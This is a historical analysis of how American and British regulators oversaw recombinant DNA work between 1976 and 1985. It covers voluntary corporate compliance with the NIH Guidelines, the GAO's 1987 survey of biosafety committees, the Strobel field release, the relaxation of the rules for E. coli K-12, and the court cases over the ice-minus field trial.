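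A company that followed the Guidelines could still lose a lawsuit. Courts had sometimes held that the usual practice of an entire profession was not careful enough. In one case, ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, because only about one in 25,000 had the disease. The court ruled that this custom did not protect a doctor whose patient developed it. The threat of a lawsuit was also weaker for some kinds of accidents than for others. An injured person might find it virtually impossible to trace a microbe to one factory, unless its engineering was distinctive enough to identify the company that made it.

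Drug companies also had to think about the FDA. It never issued the rule Califano wanted, which would have tied product approval to the Guidelines, and Irving Johnson says attitudes had changed by mid-1980. Lilly could not have known this when it applied to the RAC in June 1979. A company that expected to seek approval for a drug a few years later had good reason to build a record of compliance.

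Public opinion probably mattered too. Lilly expected many people to see risks in the first health product made with recombinant DNA, and the city of Cambridge had already made its own rules. A company that had gone through RAC review could tell its neighbours that a federal committee had examined its plans. In the few places that had made the Guidelines law, companies had to follow them anyway.

Compliance was mostly cheap for drug companies. The containment NIH recommended for large volumes resembled what they already did to keep their products free of contamination. Because the public debate came before most of the investment, they could also design their plants to meet the Guidelines and avoid expensive alterations.

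The Guidelines put some American companies at a disadvantage. The Office of Technology Assessment had little information about this, but it found that two European groups gained a head start of about a year while the Guidelines prohibited cloning the hepatitis B virus. Some European companies could use species of bacteria that the American rules did not allow. A few American drug companies also lost time because they had to build better containment facilities.

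These incentives were strongest for established drug companies. Other industries were exploring the use of engineered microbes to make chemicals and fuels or extract metals from ores, and a company making ethylene glycol did not need FDA approval. The Office of Technology Assessment was most concerned about newcomers. They had not lived through the years when legislation seemed inevitable, and they might be tempted to take shortcuts to catch up with competitors.

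### Doubts on the committee

The RAC had voted in May 1979 for mandatory compliance, and nine months of reviewing companies' proposals did not reassure its members about voluntary compliance. When they debated it in June 1980, they worried most that companies and the public would treat a favourable review as official approval, although the committee had neither the authority nor the ability to vouch for a factory. Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds". She thought it achieved none of the aims of regulation and left companies without the advantages of being unregulated.

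Most of the speakers wanted the regulatory agencies to take over. The interagency committee had been studying the question since January but had not decided what it could do. That September, the head of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal regulator of workplace safety, told NIH that her agency needed about two years to settle its policy. Fredrickson encouraged the RAC to continue for the public good until the FDA and others could develop their own oversight.

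King's objection was strong, but it did not show that ending the reviews would be better. If the RAC had refused to review companies' plans, Lilly could legally have gone ahead with its 2,000 litres without showing anyone outside the company how it would contain them. The review at least brought members and NIH officials into the plant. But the committee was limited in what it could do with the information, because for the first 16 months it had no expert in industrial fermentation. In March 1980 members were unsure which federal and state safety rules covered the ordinary fermentation that drug companies had used for years. Several said they should not keep making recommendations without a firm knowledge of large-scale production. In September the committee asked for members with this expertise, and one joined in January 1981.

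Closed sessions caused a separate dispute. The RAC had always met in public, but companies now asked it to discuss industrial applications in private. Some members opposed this and stayed away from those sessions. Their protest was understandable, but it deprived the committee of their knowledge and left the decisions to colleagues who were more comfortable with secrecy. Closed sessions also made the review less useful to the public, who could learn that the committee had approved a process but not why.

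### Handing the review to local committees

From September 1980, companies no longer had to describe their containment equipment in applications to the RAC. They only had to state the containment level at which they would work and include a copy of the registration document filed with their IBC. The RAC still decided whether the company had characterised the DNA rigorously and ruled out harmful sequences, and whether the proposed containment level was right. The company's IBC now decided whether the plant met the standards for that level.

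A working group of the RAC could still visit companies, but only to gather information, which NIH would use to update its recommendations. This was a reasonable division of labour, since the committee knew more about plasmids than about factory equipment. Under this arrangement, a body appointed by the company, with as few as two outside members, judged the safety of the company's factory, and no federal official routinely checked its conclusion.

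By about 1982, according to Walters, local institutions had taken over from the RAC what little remained of the oversight planned at Asilomar. The committee still helped write the rules, however. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee's *Minutes of Meeting* for October 1990 include a proposal to revise Appendix K, the part of the Guidelines that by then dealt with large-scale experiments.

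## How far companies complied

NIH knew how many companies had sent it the names of their committee members, but not how many followed the Guidelines. Johnson told Congress in 1982 that "most industries have decided to comply with them voluntarily", but gave no figures. Teichmann (1983) wrote in *Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research* that the few private firms in the field had "in large part" adhered to the Guidelines, citing a Senate subcommittee's report from 1978, before NIH had a scheme for companies to join. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, provided better evidence in December 1987.

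### The survey of 1987

A House committee had asked GAO whether biosafety committees were fit to review the release of engineered organisms. For *Biotechnology* (1987), GAO sent a questionnaire that May to the chairs of all 312 committees registered with NIH, 248 at universities and other institutions that had to follow the Guidelines and 64 at companies. GAO promised the chairs confidentiality to encourage candid answers, and 261 replied (84 percent), including 56 from companies.

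GAO treated some parts of the Guidelines as compulsory, such as reviewing projects and adopting emergency plans, and others as discretionary, such as monitoring the health of laboratory staff. Company committees did better on most parts of both kinds than committees at universities and other institutions bound by the Guidelines. Among company committees, 73 percent had adopted an emergency plan for laboratory accidents, compared with 41 percent of the others. Half of the companies had stricter containment rules than NIH required, compared with a fifth of the other institutions. Nine percent of company committees had held no full meeting about recombinant DNA in two years, compared with 25 percent of the others.

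Some of the companies' lead over other institutions probably had little to do with the Guidelines. Most companies that monitored their laboratory staff's health did so through a general programme that also covered other workers. More than half of the companies had facilities for growing engineered organisms in volumes above 10 litres, compared with 13 percent of the other institutions, so the companies had more reason to plan for spills.

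The companies were less open. None of their committees announced meetings to the public, though few university committees did. About a quarter of the company chairs thought outside members threatened the security of proprietary information, compared with 4 percent of the other chairs. Even so, 63 percent of the company chairs said outside members sometimes raised scientific issues that insiders would have missed.

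Ninety-eight percent of company committee chairs said their committees rarely or never turned proposals down. This could mean that the reviews were lenient, or that scientists knew the rules and submitted acceptable plans. However, 36 percent of company committees had required more containment than the Guidelines did.

All these answers came from chairs describing their own committees, and GAO did not inspect the laboratories. Not all the companies were complying voluntarily. Of the 56 company chairs, 18 said their company had to comply, and GAO noted that some local governments and federal agencies imposed the Guidelines on companies. A few of the 18 may have been wrong, because 22 chairs at institutions that had to comply thought they were doing so voluntarily. If most of the 18 were right, the good results for voluntary compliance came partly from companies that were required to comply.

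### The companies that had not registered

GAO estimated that only about half of the companies doing recombinant DNA research had registered a committee with NIH. It based this on a comparison of the 64 registered companies with three sets of data on the number of biotechnology companies in the country and the techniques they used. The estimate implies a total of roughly 130 companies. GAO gave no margin of error and did not send its questionnaire to the unregistered companies.

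Companies registered voluntarily, and those that did were probably more careful than the rest. If half of all companies had registered and 73 percent of those had emergency plans, then between 36.5 and 86.5 percent of all companies had plans, depending on whether none or all of the unregistered companies had them. The table applies the same arithmetic to three other practices in the survey. Its last column is an illustration, not a GAO finding.

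| Practice | Institutions that had to comply | Registered companies | All companies, if half had registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency plans | 41% | 73% | 37% to 87% |
| Laboratory inspections by the committee | 61% | 82% | 41% to 91% |
| Health monitoring | 30% | 66% | 33% to 83% |
| Stricter containment rules than NIH's | 20% | 50% | 25% to 75% |

The ranges are too wide to show whether most companies had emergency plans, but they are more useful for comparing companies with universities. Companies as a whole would have had slightly higher rates of health monitoring and stricter containment even if no unregistered company practiced either. They would have matched the other institutions on emergency plans if only 9 percent of the unregistered companies had one, and on inspections if about 40 percent carried them out. These comparisons depend on GAO's estimate that half of companies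 had registered. If only a third had, the lowest possible figure for health monitoring would be 22 percent, below that of the universities.

An unregistered company could still follow the Guidelines in full, appointing a committee without disclosing its members' names. Companies also had little reason to register after NIH stopped registering most experiments in 1980. Johnson may therefore have been right that most industries complied, even though only half of the companies registered. But the companies least interested in the Guidelines were also the least likely to register, so compliance was probably lower among all companies than among the registered ones.

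Inspections could have shown how far companies complied, but federal officials seldom visited company plants. The visits on record, such as those to Lilly, were to companies that had applied for approval to work with large volumes. NIH had no occasion to visit unregistered companies doing laboratory research.

### What the safety record proves

According to Talbot, scientists had made millions of recombinant clones in thousands of laboratories by 1983, and nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. He concluded from the scientific evidence that people had overestimated the hazards at the start. Companies had gone from the first cloned genes to commercial insulin without a known accident and without a federal law. This could suggest that voluntary rules had worked, but Talbot did not go that far.

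GAO warned against using the safety record to judge the committees. It accepted that the record was considered exemplary, but noted that many scientists thought the technique posed little risk compared with work on hazardous chemicals or infectious diseases. Also, by 1987, only about 16 percent of the experiments the Guidelines had originally covered still required a committee's review.

GAO's survey supports this caution. Among the company chairs who answered, 63 percent said their company had no laboratory at biosafety level 3, roughly the old P3, and another 18 percent had not used theirs since the start of 1986. Most companies were therefore working with organisms unlikely to hurt anyone even if a worker was careless. If the hazard was that low, a company that ignored the Guidelines would probably have had the same clean record as one that followed them, and the record would support having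 no rules as much as it supports voluntary ones.

NIH may also not have heard of some problems. In the two years before the survey, 24 percent of the company committees had reported a violation to an authority inside the company, but only 4 percent had reported one to NIH. Many of the internal reports may have concerned minor lapses, but they show that companies could have violations even when NIH's files listed none. NIH later found that gene therapy researchers, too, had not sent it many of the required safety reports.

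Committees could also miss experiments. A quarter of the company chairs and 35 percent of the others thought it at least somewhat likely that someone at their institution could do research that needed review without the committee's knowledge. GAO tested this by comparing the survey with its data on researchers' plans in 1984, when at least one scientist at each of 25 universities was considering releasing an engineered organism within one to five years. In 1987, 16 of the 25 committee chairs at those universities said that they had reviewed no such proposal and expected none in the next two years. Probably some, but not all, of the scientists had dropped their plans.

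### The Montana State breach

One of these chairs, at Montana State University, had told GAO that he expected no proposals for releases, but in the summer of 1987 he turned out to be wrong. He did not know that Gary Strobel, a plant pathologist there, was using recombinant DNA technology and planning a release. The chairman had written to every department to ask about such projects, but Strobel had not answered.

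Strobel wanted to test whether an altered strain of the bacterium *Pseudomonas syringae* could combat Dutch elm disease, which had killed elms across North America. An EPA official told him he needed the agency's approval first. He applied on 15 June and injected the bacteria into 14 elms on campus three days later. He did not ask the biosafety committee to review the experiment until 13 July. It later emerged that he had done similar experiments in four states as early as 1983.

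The university had done recombinant DNA research for several years but did not officially set up a biosafety committee until December 1986. The committee's chairman and a university administrator told GAO that the administration and some researchers had been lethargic about setting it up. The university had therefore already failed to meet the condition attached to its federal money before Strobel ignored the committee.

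Strobel told newspapers that his experiment was an act of "civil disobedience", because he did not want the review to interfere with his field-testing schedule. He later said that he had spoken in anger and his actions were wrong. In his published defence, *Strobel*, he argued that the bacteria were not genetically engineered and that the NIH Guidelines did not apply. The university's committee partly agreed. It thought the strain probably contained no recombinant DNA, which would put it outside the Guidelines, but found that the release came under the EPA's rules as a genetically engineered microbial pesticide. The case is therefore better evidence that a committee might know little about its own campus than that the Guidelines were breached.

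The EPA punished Strobel lightly. It required him to find a co-sponsor for any experiment he submitted over the next year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Chastizes Professor for Bacteria Test* (1987). The agency also told him to get the biosafety committee's review before he applied. John Moore, the EPA official responsible for pesticides, conceded that some might call the sanctions mild, and an assistant administrator told GAO that the agency could do nothing else. The day after Strobel voluntarily destroyed the trees, the university's president reprimanded him.

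Brock reported in *Campus Reacts to Strobel* that Strobel's colleagues were much harsher about him than the university's top officials were. The officials said they welcomed the attention to how federal rules affect science. The committee's chairman worried that leniency in a low-risk case would encourage researchers to decide for themselves which experiments needed review.

Companies were among those who wanted a heavier penalty. The Christian Science Monitor's *Playing fast and loose with genetic engineering research rules* reported that the Industrial Biotechnology Association urged the EPA to "throw the book at Gary Strobel". The association probably feared that a reckless professor would damage the reputation of an industry that wanted to be trusted without new laws. A week later, the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that a company, Westbridge, had earlier field-tested other bacteria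 that Strobel had designed to make alfalfa grow faster. Critics charged that these bacteria were also genetically engineered. If so, Westbridge had made the first release of an engineered organism into the environment.

### The British duty to notify

Britain required companies by law to report at least part of their work. The government set up the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG) in 1976 to advise on the safety of experiments, and at first scientists notified it voluntarily. The Press' *New rules for genetic biologists* (1978) reports 100 notified experiments from 27 centres in the previous year. In June 1978 the MP Leo Abse asked the education secretary, Shirley Williams, which companies GMAG had spoken to about industry's "reluctance" to submit notifications. She named six, including Glaxo, ICI and Pfizer, and the industry's trade association. According to Hansard's *Genetic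 engineering and manipulation*, part of the official record of Parliament, she also said she had no reason to suppose that any laboratory was failing to notify.

From 1 August 1978, scientists were legally required to notify both GMAG and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. The HSE had to make sure that scientists sought GMAG's advice and followed it. According to Taylor's *Regulatory Oversight of the Use of Genetically Modified Organisms*, HSE inspectors used GMAG's guidance to judge whether a laboratory was complying with the Health and Safety at Work Act, and the HSE could prosecute employers. A British company therefore had to report its cloning experiments to a body that could send an inspector, while most American companies did not have to report theirs.

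The British duty under the 1978 regulations covered only the construction of an engineered organism, not its later use in a factory or its release into the environment. Abse asked why the regulations excluded the use of the products, and the minister, John Grant, replied that the Act already provided the means of protecting workers and the public (Hansard, 1978). Britain therefore relied, like the United States, on voluntary notification for large-scale work, the stage at which American companies most often came to the RAC. An important difference was that British factories still came under the Act's general safety duties and HSE inspection.

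Companies in both countries worried about trade secrets. GMAG had a special scheme under which only members who had signed a confidentiality declaration and had no conflict of interest could consider confidential proposals. Abse was suspicious of the scheme, partly because 10 of the 14 people on the subcommittee that dealt with its procedures worked for drug and chemical firms. Williams replied that this subcommittee considered only the procedure for examining proposals, not the proposals themselves.

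According to Teichmann, the system worked fairly well, but GMAG often lost its experts when many members withdrew at once. Most members also intended to pass on what they learned to the groups they represented, which included trade unions. The RAC had a similar problem when some members boycotted its closed sessions. Legal authority meant that a British company could not avoid review of a new construction by staying silent, but the conflict between secrecy and expert review remained.

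The British rules also relaxed over the following decade. In 1984 the government replaced GMAG with an advisory committee under the Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw the HSE. In Hansard's *Genetic manipulation advisory group*, the minister, Peter Brooke, explained that experts increasingly thought the hazards were real but smaller than people had feared. He also pointed to the growing use of large-scale industrial processes. Lower estimates of the risk had weakened the American rules too, but the British government gave the work to a workplace safety regulator that already had power over companies.

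Taylor, the new committee's secretary, thought that the British system had protected health without hindering the technology. His official position gave him a reason to think so. Low hazards would explain the British safety record equally well, as they would the American one. He also called the voluntary notification of large-scale work and releases successful, although Parliament's written answers of 1978 show that voluntary notification of experiments had needed some persuasion. In 1989, new regulations made companies notify the HSE of planned releases at least 90 days in advance. The regulations also brought large-scale use under the law, but companies no longer had to give advance notice each time they did low-risk factory work, as they had under the voluntary arrangements.

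## The relaxation of the guidelines, 1978 to 1982

Under the 1976 Guidelines, a biologist could not start a permitted experiment until her local committee and an office at NIH had both reviewed it. By July 1981, she could usually start without prior review if she used *E. coli* K-12, as most did. NIH made this change through four large revisions and many small ones, nearly always on the RAC's advice, so the committee itself recommended giving up most of its work. Talbot lists 13 notices of changes in the *Federal Register* between April 1979 and August 1982.

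### Four revisions

The December 1978 revision ended NIH's advance review of most experiments. From January 1979, an IBC could approve them itself. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the Office of Recombinant DNA Activities still kept a register of projects and reviewed the IBCs' decisions, but researchers no longer had to wait for that review before starting work.

The same revision exempted five classes of experiment from the rules, so researchers could do them without anyone's approval. Four covered particular kinds of DNA: DNA that stayed outside any living organism or virus, DNA that came entirely from one virus or plasmid, a bacterium's own DNA copied in the same species, and DNA from species known to exchange genes in nature. The fifth covered any other experiments that the NIH Director, with the RAC's advice and after public comment, judged to pose no significant risk.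 This class, which still appears in a later edition of the rules, NIH's *Appendix C. Exemptions*, made it possible to exempt more work later without rewriting the Guidelines.

Fredrickson welcomed the shift towards local committees. He thought scientists' early preference for NIH review had made it hard to regain a balance between local judgement and national standards. In 1979 he wrote that responsibilities were starting to return to the research institutions, "where I believe they belong". He also considered it an achievement that the new Guidelines provided for their own eventual elimination.

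In September 1979 a divided RAC voted for the next revision, which would ease the rules for K-12. Three members were among those who wrote to Fredrickson to object. Inside NIH, a new member of the Office of Recombinant DNA Activities wrote a long analysis arguing that the minority was right. In December a biologist at Harvard Medical School wrote to Fredrickson asking him to reconsider. The biologist accepted that the research would produce exciting results, but warned that exemptions and lower containment would speed up the work and increase its potential hazards.

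The revision that NIH published in January 1980 did not exempt K-12 completely. Johnson records that it lowered physical containment for only some K-12 experiments. Most K-12 experiments could now go ahead at the lowest containment level. Many researchers using K-12 now only had to notify their IBC, instead of sending NIH the details of their experiments. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that this released about 80 percent of experiments from the Memorandum of Understanding and Agreement, the form that Charles Thomas had failed to file at Harvard.

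In November 1980 NIH abolished the form for everyone and stopped registering experiments whose containment levels the Guidelines already specified. An IBC no longer had to report its ordinary decisions to NIH. The forms had let NIH see whether committees across the country interpreted the rules the same way and whether some were doing poor work. Now NIH would learn of a problem only if someone at the institution reported a significant violation, accident or illness. The Guidelines did not define "significant".

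The November revision also lowered containment for more kinds of host. By April 1981 researchers could do about 85 percent of permitted experiments at the lowest containment levels, and fewer than 15 percent needed an IBC's approval in advance. Apart from companies' large cultures, NIH approved in advance only experiments without an assigned containment level, new hosts and vectors, a few classes that needed case-by-case approval, and requests for exceptions. This saved a great deal of time, but a local committee of five or six people was less likely than the RAC to notice an omission like the unmentioned nerve toxin.

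Representatives of the local committees then wrote to the RAC asking for relief. The RAC voted to exempt research with K-12 and a few other hosts, and NIH published the exemption on 1 July 1981. Researchers no longer had to notify even their own IBC of most recombinant DNA work. McGarity and Bayer (1983) point out in *Federal Regulation of Emerging Genetic Technologies* that the new text kept the 10-litre limit.

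### The evidence about K-12

Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama in Birmingham and a member of the RAC, had at first favoured strict controls. He attended Asilomar and agreed to the voluntary pause. He then built a strain of K-12 that would die if it escaped, because it needed nutrients that are scarce in nature and was harmed by bile and sunlight. NIH required data on how rarely the strain survived before certifying it at the EK2 level, which it did by January 1977.

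Roy Curtiss's work on the risks changed his mind. In April 1977 he wrote to Fredrickson that he now thought K-12 experiments harmless and wanted lower containment for them. McGarity and Bayer call this perhaps the most dramatic reassessment by any scientist. The survival tests supported his view for the strain he had weakened, under laboratory conditions. They could not show whether ordinary K-12, which most researchers used, would die as readily, or what either strain would do in a person who swallowed a large dose. The case for ordinary K-12 depended on other evidence about the strain.

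Some researchers relied on experience. One wrote to Fredrickson that spring that restricting most P1 and P2 work had been an error of judgement, citing discussions with others and six months of observing people in the writer's laboratory. Six months in one laboratory is weak evidence about an accident that might happen once in many years.

The most influential evidence came from a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. It brought in specialists on infection, whose advice Fredrickson thought the first Guidelines had lacked. The participants pooled old and new results on K-12 and the plasmids and viruses used with it. To cause disease and spread, a gut bacterium needs several traits at once, such as the ability to settle in the bowel and to survive the journey to another person. K-12 lacks most of them, and an experimenter usually added one gene or less to the thousands it already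 had. According to Talbot, the experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen.

That conclusion is broader than the one Fredrickson drew in 1979, when he wrote that K-12 was unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. A bacterium that could not start an epidemic might still harm a worker who swallowed it, for example by making a hormone in the gut for a few days. The results also applied only to K-12. NIH had to call further meetings on viruses and plant pathogens before it could finish the 1978 revision, and the ban on cloning genes for potent toxins stayed in place.

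Another argument was that bacteria already recombined foreign DNA in nature. In 1977 a genetics laboratory at Stanford reported moving DNA from *Staphylococcus*, a genus that includes human pathogens, into the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*. That year Shing Chang and Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, reported that *E. coli* could use a restriction enzyme to cut and join foreign DNA inside the cell. Such results weakened the claim that recombinant molecules were entirely new. But the researchers had treated the cells to make them take up DNA, so the experiments did not show how often this happened in nature. Gene combinations that arise naturally can also be dangerous, as when antibiotic resistance spreads between bacteria.

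Natural exchange could also be an argument for wider rules. In June 1977, the head of the laboratory that did the *Staphylococcus* work wrote to Fredrickson after hearing that an NIH committee was considering whether to extend the Guidelines to other forms of genetic exchange. NIH instead used natural exchange as a reason for exemption.

### The proposal for a voluntary code

In April 1981 David Baltimore and the Stanford biologist Allan Campbell proposed turning the Guidelines into a voluntary code of laboratory practice. The code would have lowered containment for most experiments, apart from the prohibited ones, and removed all penalties for ignoring the rules. Universities would have been free to comply or not, as companies already were. In the 1970s Baltimore had been among the scientists who wanted NIH to set a common standard.

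The RAC discussed the proposal on 23 April and referred it to the Working Group on Revision of the Guidelines. The working group, chaired by Susan Gottesman, a molecular biologist at NIH, met in June and July. It did not agree that the Guidelines should become voluntary, but it suggested deleting the detailed rules on IBC membership, which would have removed the requirement for outside members that NIH had added in 1978.

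In September Baltimore offered a compromise that combined parts of both plans. The RAC amended it, and NIH published the result for comment on 4 December. Unlike his first proposal, this draft also dropped the list of prohibited experiments. It only advised against cloning toxin genes and against giving organisms drug resistance they did not already have.

Three days later NIH published an alternative at Gottesman's request. Her proposal kept the Guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and required NIH or an IBC to review certain experiments before they began. On 8 February 1982 the RAC adopted it by 17 votes to 3. NIH published the new Guidelines on 21 April.

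The committee had thus rejected a draft it had written five months earlier. New science is unlikely to explain such a quick reversal. McGarity and Bayer report strong support in the public comments for keeping mandatory federal controls, and say that NIH settled for relaxing the rules. The comments probably persuaded some members, though others may simply have preferred Gottesman's text.

Her version still relaxed the rules. Those in force by the end of 1982 exempted many more classes of experiment than the 1978 Guidelines had, set lower containment for the rest and required prior approval less often. But NIH could still cut off a scientist's funding, as it had already done to Martin Cline.

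### Hazard or interest

Fredrickson and many molecular biologists believed that NIH relaxed the rules because the hazards had proved smaller than people feared. Their best evidence was the agreement among infectious disease specialists, who knew more about epidemics than the molecular biologists and had less to gain from lighter rules. Some scientists who had raised the alarm also changed their minds. One who had joined the 1974 call for a pause wrote in October 1977 that infectious disease specialists agreed almost unanimously that a piece of foreign DNA could not make K-12 infectious, or even enable it to live in people. The clean safety record was also consistent with Fredrickson's view.

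Sheldon Krimsky, who had served on the citizens' group in Cambridge, and the historian Susan Wright gave more weight to the interests of those involved. They argued that scientists who feared regulation and companies that hoped for profits both had reason to promote reassuring conclusions, and that the question of risk narrowed to whether K-12 could cause an epidemic, which was the easiest question to answer. Wright's *Molecular Politics* discusses the Falmouth meeting, along with similar ones at Bethesda and at Ascot in England, in a chapter called "Defusing the Controversy", which is followed by one called "Derailing Legislation".

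NIH issued the relaxed Guidelines in December 1978, four months before it proposed its first plan for a programme to assess the risks. It completed the plan in September 1979, the same month that the RAC voted to ease the K-12 rules. In June 1981 NIH agreed with most scientists that the risk now looked smaller, but added that "there still remain selected areas where data are insufficient to determine risk". Three weeks later it published the K-12 exemption.

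The scientists could reply that K-12 was the organism they knew best, and that the gaps lay mostly elsewhere. They could also point out that opponents of the research had sued in May 1977 to stop one of the direct tests. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH planned to put DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus, into K-12 and see whether exposed mice became infected. The court refused an injunction in March 1978. Rowe, Martin and their colleagues reported in 1979 that mice given bacteria carrying the viral DNA in a plasmid did not become infected. The result was reassuring, but it concerned one virus and came too late to support the 1978 revision.

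Fear of legislation as an explanation closely fits the events of early 1977. On 23 February NIH invited leading scientists to read passages from the proposed bills, including heavy penalties, and Fredrickson recalled that any remaining indifference among them disappeared within about two weeks. Curtiss wrote his letter on 12 April. By June, the month of the Falmouth meeting, Curtiss (1977) was also criticising the definition of recombinant DNA in the congressional proposals. However, the RAC had begun redrafting the Guidelines in January, before the first of that year's bills, and NIH had already certified Curtiss's strain. Scientists had doubts about the rules before Congress threatened to make them law. The bills gave them a reason to press those doubts in public, and probably to state them with more confidence than the evidence justified.

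The main bills had stalled before the first major revision took effect, but NIH relaxed the rules further in 1980 and again in 1981. Fear of legislation is therefore a poor explanation for those later changes.

It is harder to judge whether commercial motives contributed to the relaxation. Drug companies were interested early. An article found with Fornell's 1977 letter describes plans for recombinant DNA work at Upjohn and Abbott, partly with Curtiss's strain, and quotes an Abbott research director as saying that "the risks are hypothetical". In June 1980, five months before the November revision, the Supreme Court ruled that inventors could patent engineered organisms. McGarity and Bayer noted that anxiety about the research declined just as its commercial value became clear, and that the 1981 exemption covered the bacterium that industry would probably use most at first.

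But companies gained little legally from the exemption, because the Guidelines had never bound them. Their main complaint was the 10-litre limit, which NIH kept when it exempted K-12. Most of the people the revisions freed from compulsory review were university scientists, and in September 1981 *The Chronicle of Higher Education* described the proposed deregulation as a boon to them. Krimsky and Wright could answer that many companies followed the Guidelines by choice, and that some university biologists now had a stake in the new firms. That would explain why some RAC members wanted lighter rules, but not why the committee voted 17 to 3 against a voluntary code in 1982, when investors were already putting money into genetic engineering.

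The guidelines therefore seem to have been relaxed mainly because the hazards were smaller than first thought, at least for K-12. Britain's relaxation in the 1980s supports this. Krimsky and Wright's account better explains why scientists sounded so certain in 1977, and why NIH lowered containment for other hosts while its own programme was still collecting data.

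## Field releases and the move to federal regulators

The 1976 Guidelines banned deliberate release, meaning any experiment that put an organism containing recombinant DNA into the open environment. Fredrickson explained that such experiments were not yet feasible. If they became feasible, NIH could reconsider the ban, but would then have to consider the environmental effects. NIH warned in its environmental impact statement on the Guidelines that an escaped organism might find a niche and multiply, and that stopping the experiments would not then stop it spreading. The D.C. Circuit's *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (1985), an appeals court ruling on a planned field trial, recounts this history and NIH's response when scientists wanted to work outdoors.

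### Permission without a standard

The 1978 revision let the NIH Director make exceptions to the ban case by case. The RAC and members of the public had supported exceptions for experiments with a compelling purpose, such as measuring the risks of a release. Fredrickson declined to limit exceptions to such experiments or to require a clear benefit to society. When some commenters asked for definite standards, he referred the question to the RAC.

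By May 1984, the RAC had still not set any standards for approving field releases. That month, in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*, Judge John Sirica of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia concluded that an applicant only had to persuade the RAC, ideally by a majority vote, and then the NIH Director.

By then NIH had approved three releases. In August 1981 it allowed Ronald Davis of Stanford to plant corn engineered to store protein better. In April 1983 it allowed John Sanford of Cornell to test whether pollen could carry new genes into tomato and tobacco plants. Practical problems prevented both trials.

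The third application came from Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos of the University of California, Berkeley. Some common bacteria on leaves make a protein on which ice crystals start to form, as the EPA (1985) explained when it approved a similar product. Without the protein, a plant can survive a light frost unharmed. Lindow and Panopoulos had altered the bacteria so that they no longer triggered ice formation. The altered strains became known as ice-minus bacteria, and the two hoped that applying them to crops would crowd out the natural bacteria and lengthen the growing season.

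The scientists applied in September 1982 to treat potatoes, tomatoes, beans and other crops at six sites. NIH invited public comments and received none. In October RAC members raised concerns about the number of sites, gaps in the information, and possible effects on rainfall. They recommended approval by seven votes to five, with two abstentions, but the Director, James Wyngaarden, postponed his decision. The scientists submitted a modified plan for one site, which the RAC supported by 19 votes to none in April 1983. Wyngaarden approved it on 1 June.

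The committee did its job in one respect, since a close vote led to a much smaller experiment. But its minutes included very little about what the bacteria might do outside the plot.

### The lawsuit

In September 1983 the Foundation on Economic Trends, two other environmental groups and two individuals sued the responsible federal officials. One of the individuals was Jeremy Rifkin, the foundation's president and a well-known opponent of genetic engineering. The plaintiffs relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires a federal agency to write a detailed environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. If the agency doubts that the effects would be significant, it can first write a shorter environmental assessment to find out. It may go ahead once it has properly considered the consequences and published its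 reasoning. NIH had written neither document for the Berkeley trial.

Peter Raven, director of the Missouri Botanical Garden, supported the suit with an affidavit. According to EBSCO's *Genetically Altered Bacteria Are Released into the Environment*, he said the scientists had not tested enough for hazards and that the RAC had no ecologist to judge the consequences of a release.

On 16 May 1984, nine days before the field trial was due to start, Sirica halted it until he could decide the case. He also barred NIH from approving any other release at the institutions it funded. He said he was not competent to judge the science and was deciding only whether NIH had followed the law. NIH argued that the RAC's review was equivalent to the review NEPA required. Sirica was not persuaded, partly because NIH had no standards to apply.

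On 27 February 1985, the appeals court upheld the order against the Berkeley trial. A RAC reviewer had written, in a sentence taken almost word for word from the applicants' proposal, that wind or insects might carry some bacteria away from the plot, but that few live cells would travel and natural processes would limit their survival. The judges found nothing else in the record about the effects of dispersal, including what the surviving cells might do.

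The university replied that ice-minus strains already existed in nature, and that strains altered with chemicals had caused no harm in the field. But its scientists had told NIH that their bacteria would be more stable and more competitive than the chemically altered ones. Those traits made the new bacteria useful but weakened the evidence for their safety.

The court lifted the wider ban, so NIH could approve other releases if it examined each one properly. It also told NIH to consider whether releases in general required an impact statement. Judge George MacKinnon agreed with the result but was more sympathetic to the RAC. He understood why its scientists had voted unanimously for releasing organisms that were substantially the same as those already living there. He also thought the foundation should have raised its objections when NIH asked for comments, instead of delaying the experiment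 afterwards.

MacKinnon had a point about the delay, and neither court found that the bacteria were dangerous. But an ecologist on the committee might have asked the missing question at the first meeting, since the RAC's members knew far more about altering a bacterium than about how it would compete on a neighbouring farm.

### Stopping a university but not a company

The university argued that because NEPA binds federal agencies, a court could not use it to stop anyone else. The appeals court rejected this argument. It reasoned that the university received NIH money for recombinant DNA research, so under the Guidelines it could not release an engineered organism without NIH's approval. That approval was a federal action, and the government conceded that it was a major one, so NIH had to comply with NEPA before giving it. Because NIH had not complied, its approval was invalid, and the university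 would have been releasing the organism without the permission it needed. The court could therefore stop both NIH and the university.

The university also objected that its duty to seek approval came from accepting grants, not from a statute. The judges thought this did not affect their power to issue the order. Because the university had agreed to the grant conditions, the judges did not have to decide whether federal funding alone would have justified the order.

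This reasoning did not apply to a company without NIH money, because the company did not need NIH's approval. It could submit a planned release to the RAC under Part VI, the voluntary scheme, and NIH had considered some releases in this way. But a favourable review gave the company no new legal permission, and if a court had cancelled the review, the Guidelines would not have prevented the release. Sirica agreed with NIH that the foundation would probably lose on these trials, because they involved no federal funding, NIH had no authority over them and companies submitted them by choice. He expressly left Part VI applications out of his order.

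The foundation tried again, arguing that NIH had an enforceable policy of regulating private firms. In June 1985 Judge Aubrey Robinson refused to stop NIH from reviewing companies' releases. According to the Pink Sheet, a drug industry newsletter, he found "no legal grounds to compel NIH to regulate private firms".

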